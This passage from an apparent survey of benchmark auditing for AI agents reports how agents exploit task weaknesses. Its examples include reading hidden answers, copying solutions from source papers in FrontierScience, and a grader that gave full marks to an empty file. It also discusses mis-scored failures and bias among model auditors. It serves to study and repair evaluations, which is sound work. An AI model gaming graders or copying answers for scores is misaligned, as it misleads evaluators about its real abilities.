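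| Weakness | Meaning | Repair | AutoLab tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer source | The solution is public and the agent can find it | Use new or unpublished problems and remove details that identify the source | 4 |
| Hidden state | The agent can read material that should be secret | Keep answers and tests in a separate environment | 8 |
| Generation mechanism | The data follow a pattern that gives the answer away | Vary the pattern and keep its settings secret | 1 |
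| Interaction feedback | Repeated scores or error messages reveal the answer | Limit what the grader reveals | 0 |
| Evaluation pipeline | The grader rewards something other than the intended work | Validate the submission, use fresh inputs and reset the environment between trials | 11 |

Of the 24 exposed AutoLab tasks, 19 are exposed through hidden state or the evaluation pipeline. Many of them share the same few construction errors, so a builder could repair several tasks at once.

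An agent can have access to a shortcut without using it. In one AutoLab task, the agent could have read the expected results of a database operation, but it wrote a real program instead. In another, the agent was supposed to search for the shortest fixed list of comparisons that sorts 16 items, but it submitted a published solution and received full marks. According to the study's summary, 66.7% of AutoLab tasks showed "exposures and reward hacking". That figure counts tasks with a weakness, including those that agents solved honestly.

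The figure for FrontierScience, a set of research problems from OpenAI, measures what agents actually did. The judge rated the score misleading in 331 of 494 successful attempts (67.0%), mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On 53 attempts with human labels, the judge identified 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two honest attempts. Copying may therefore be more common than the judge's count suggests.

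To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues define the gap

$$
G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}
$$

where the terms are the scores with and without the shortcut. They could calculate it in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from WildClawBench, whose grader gave full marks to an empty file in place of a summary of a book chapter. These are selected cases, so they show how severe the problem can be, not how much a typical score is inflated.

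### Replaying failed attempts

Scores can also be too low. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, examined each attempt's actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

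| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Wrong grading | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the verifier rejected the answer. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one agent ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

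Suppose an agent scores 40% and its failures resemble those in the sample. Correcting the grading would add about 6.4 points, and dropping the broken tasks would bring the score to almost 48%. But Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures. If the same benchmarks also pass some incomplete work, as τ-bench does, the true score could be lower than this estimate, or even below the original 40%.

The verdicts also depend on the reviewer. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, Claude attributed 7.7% of failures to the benchmark, GPT-5.5 attributed 13.5%, and the two human groups attributed 13.5% and 20.2%. Dong and colleagues had selected many of these attempts because they were difficult, so disagreement would be lower on a random sample. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight cases of wrong grading instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten, so benchmarks that publish only text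 logs are harder to audit.

### Shared blind spots

Model auditors cost so little that a builder can run one on every task, and fatigue doesn't affect how they check details such as file names. They also lack some of the habits that mislead people. Tu and colleagues suggest that task authors overlook gaps because their own solution makes the missing details seem obvious, which would explain why careful experts missed a wrong file name that a model could catch by comparing two lines.

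A generated benchmark may have the opposite problem, because an auditor may share the misunderstanding that led a model to write a wrong solution and a matching verifier. The auditor will then find the task's four parts consistent and miss the error. The translation tests that favored the models that generated them give some reason for concern, but none of these audits compares a model's ability to find faults in its own tasks with its ability to find them in another model's.

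The BixBench results offer an indirect test of whether different models miss the same things. If the five models' misses were independent, the expected share of corrections that all five missed would be the product of their individual miss rates:

$$
\frac{11}{24}\times\frac{12}{24}\times\frac{13}{24}\times\frac{15}{24}\times\frac{16}{24}\;\approx\;0.052
$$

That is about one of the 24, but the models together missed four. Their misses therefore overlap somewhat, although the numbers are small and some corrections may be hard for anyone to anticipate. For three of the four, at least one model flagged the right area but not the exact problem. All five models entirely missed the fourth, an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio".

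The overlap is only partial. Five models together found seven more corrections than the best single model, and only GPT-5.4 reported judge models that favored one method over valid alternatives. So an auditor from a different company than the task writer should help, but would not remove every shared error.

Evidence from running a task depends less on a model's judgment. BenchMeUp's replays and NatureGym's trial runs both exposed faults that agents had missed. But a run cannot reveal a wrong answer that the reference solution gives and the verifier accepts, so someone who knows the subject still has to check a sample of the tasks.

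### Whether an audit makes a benchmark easier

Scores usually rise when maintainers remove flagged tasks. Wang and colleagues report average increases of 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2 when they dropped every task that ABA had flagged with access to agents' attempts. They take the increases as a sign that faulty tasks distort the measurement of ability, but removing hard, fair tasks would also raise scores.

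If a model scores *s* on the whole benchmark and *f* on the flagged tasks, which make up a share *r*, then removing them changes its score by

$$
\Delta = \frac{r\,(s-f)}{1-r}
$$

For example, if 10% of the tasks are flagged and a model with a score of 80% passes 40% of them, removing them raises its score by 4.4 points. The increase is the same whatever the reason the model failed those tasks. An auditor that flagged whatever models found difficult would therefore also produce a large increase, by making the benchmark easier.

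Wang and colleagues have two partial replies. ABA's rubric separates difficulty from ambiguity, and its main audit includes no attempts, so it cannot select tasks by their results. When the auditor does see attempts, it also flags a fair number of tasks that the agents passed. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the auditor flags only failures, but the auditor could still be biased toward them. A stronger test would be to remove an equal number of unflagged tasks with similar pass rates and measure how much of the increase remains.

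Removing flagged tasks also changes rankings. After Wang and colleagues dropped all of them from SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries kept their places, but one agent rose eight places and another fell eight. Many entries were within a point or two of each other, so small changes in the set of tasks could reorder them. When they dropped only the tasks with major faults, most of the top 15 moved by two places or fewer.

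Repairing flagged tasks, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers did, avoids much of this problem because the hard tasks stay in the benchmark. Both BenchGuard and ABA suggest a repair with each finding, but Tu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether the findings were correct, not whether the repairs worked. A repair can also reveal too much of the solution, for example by adding the developer's whole approach to the instruction.
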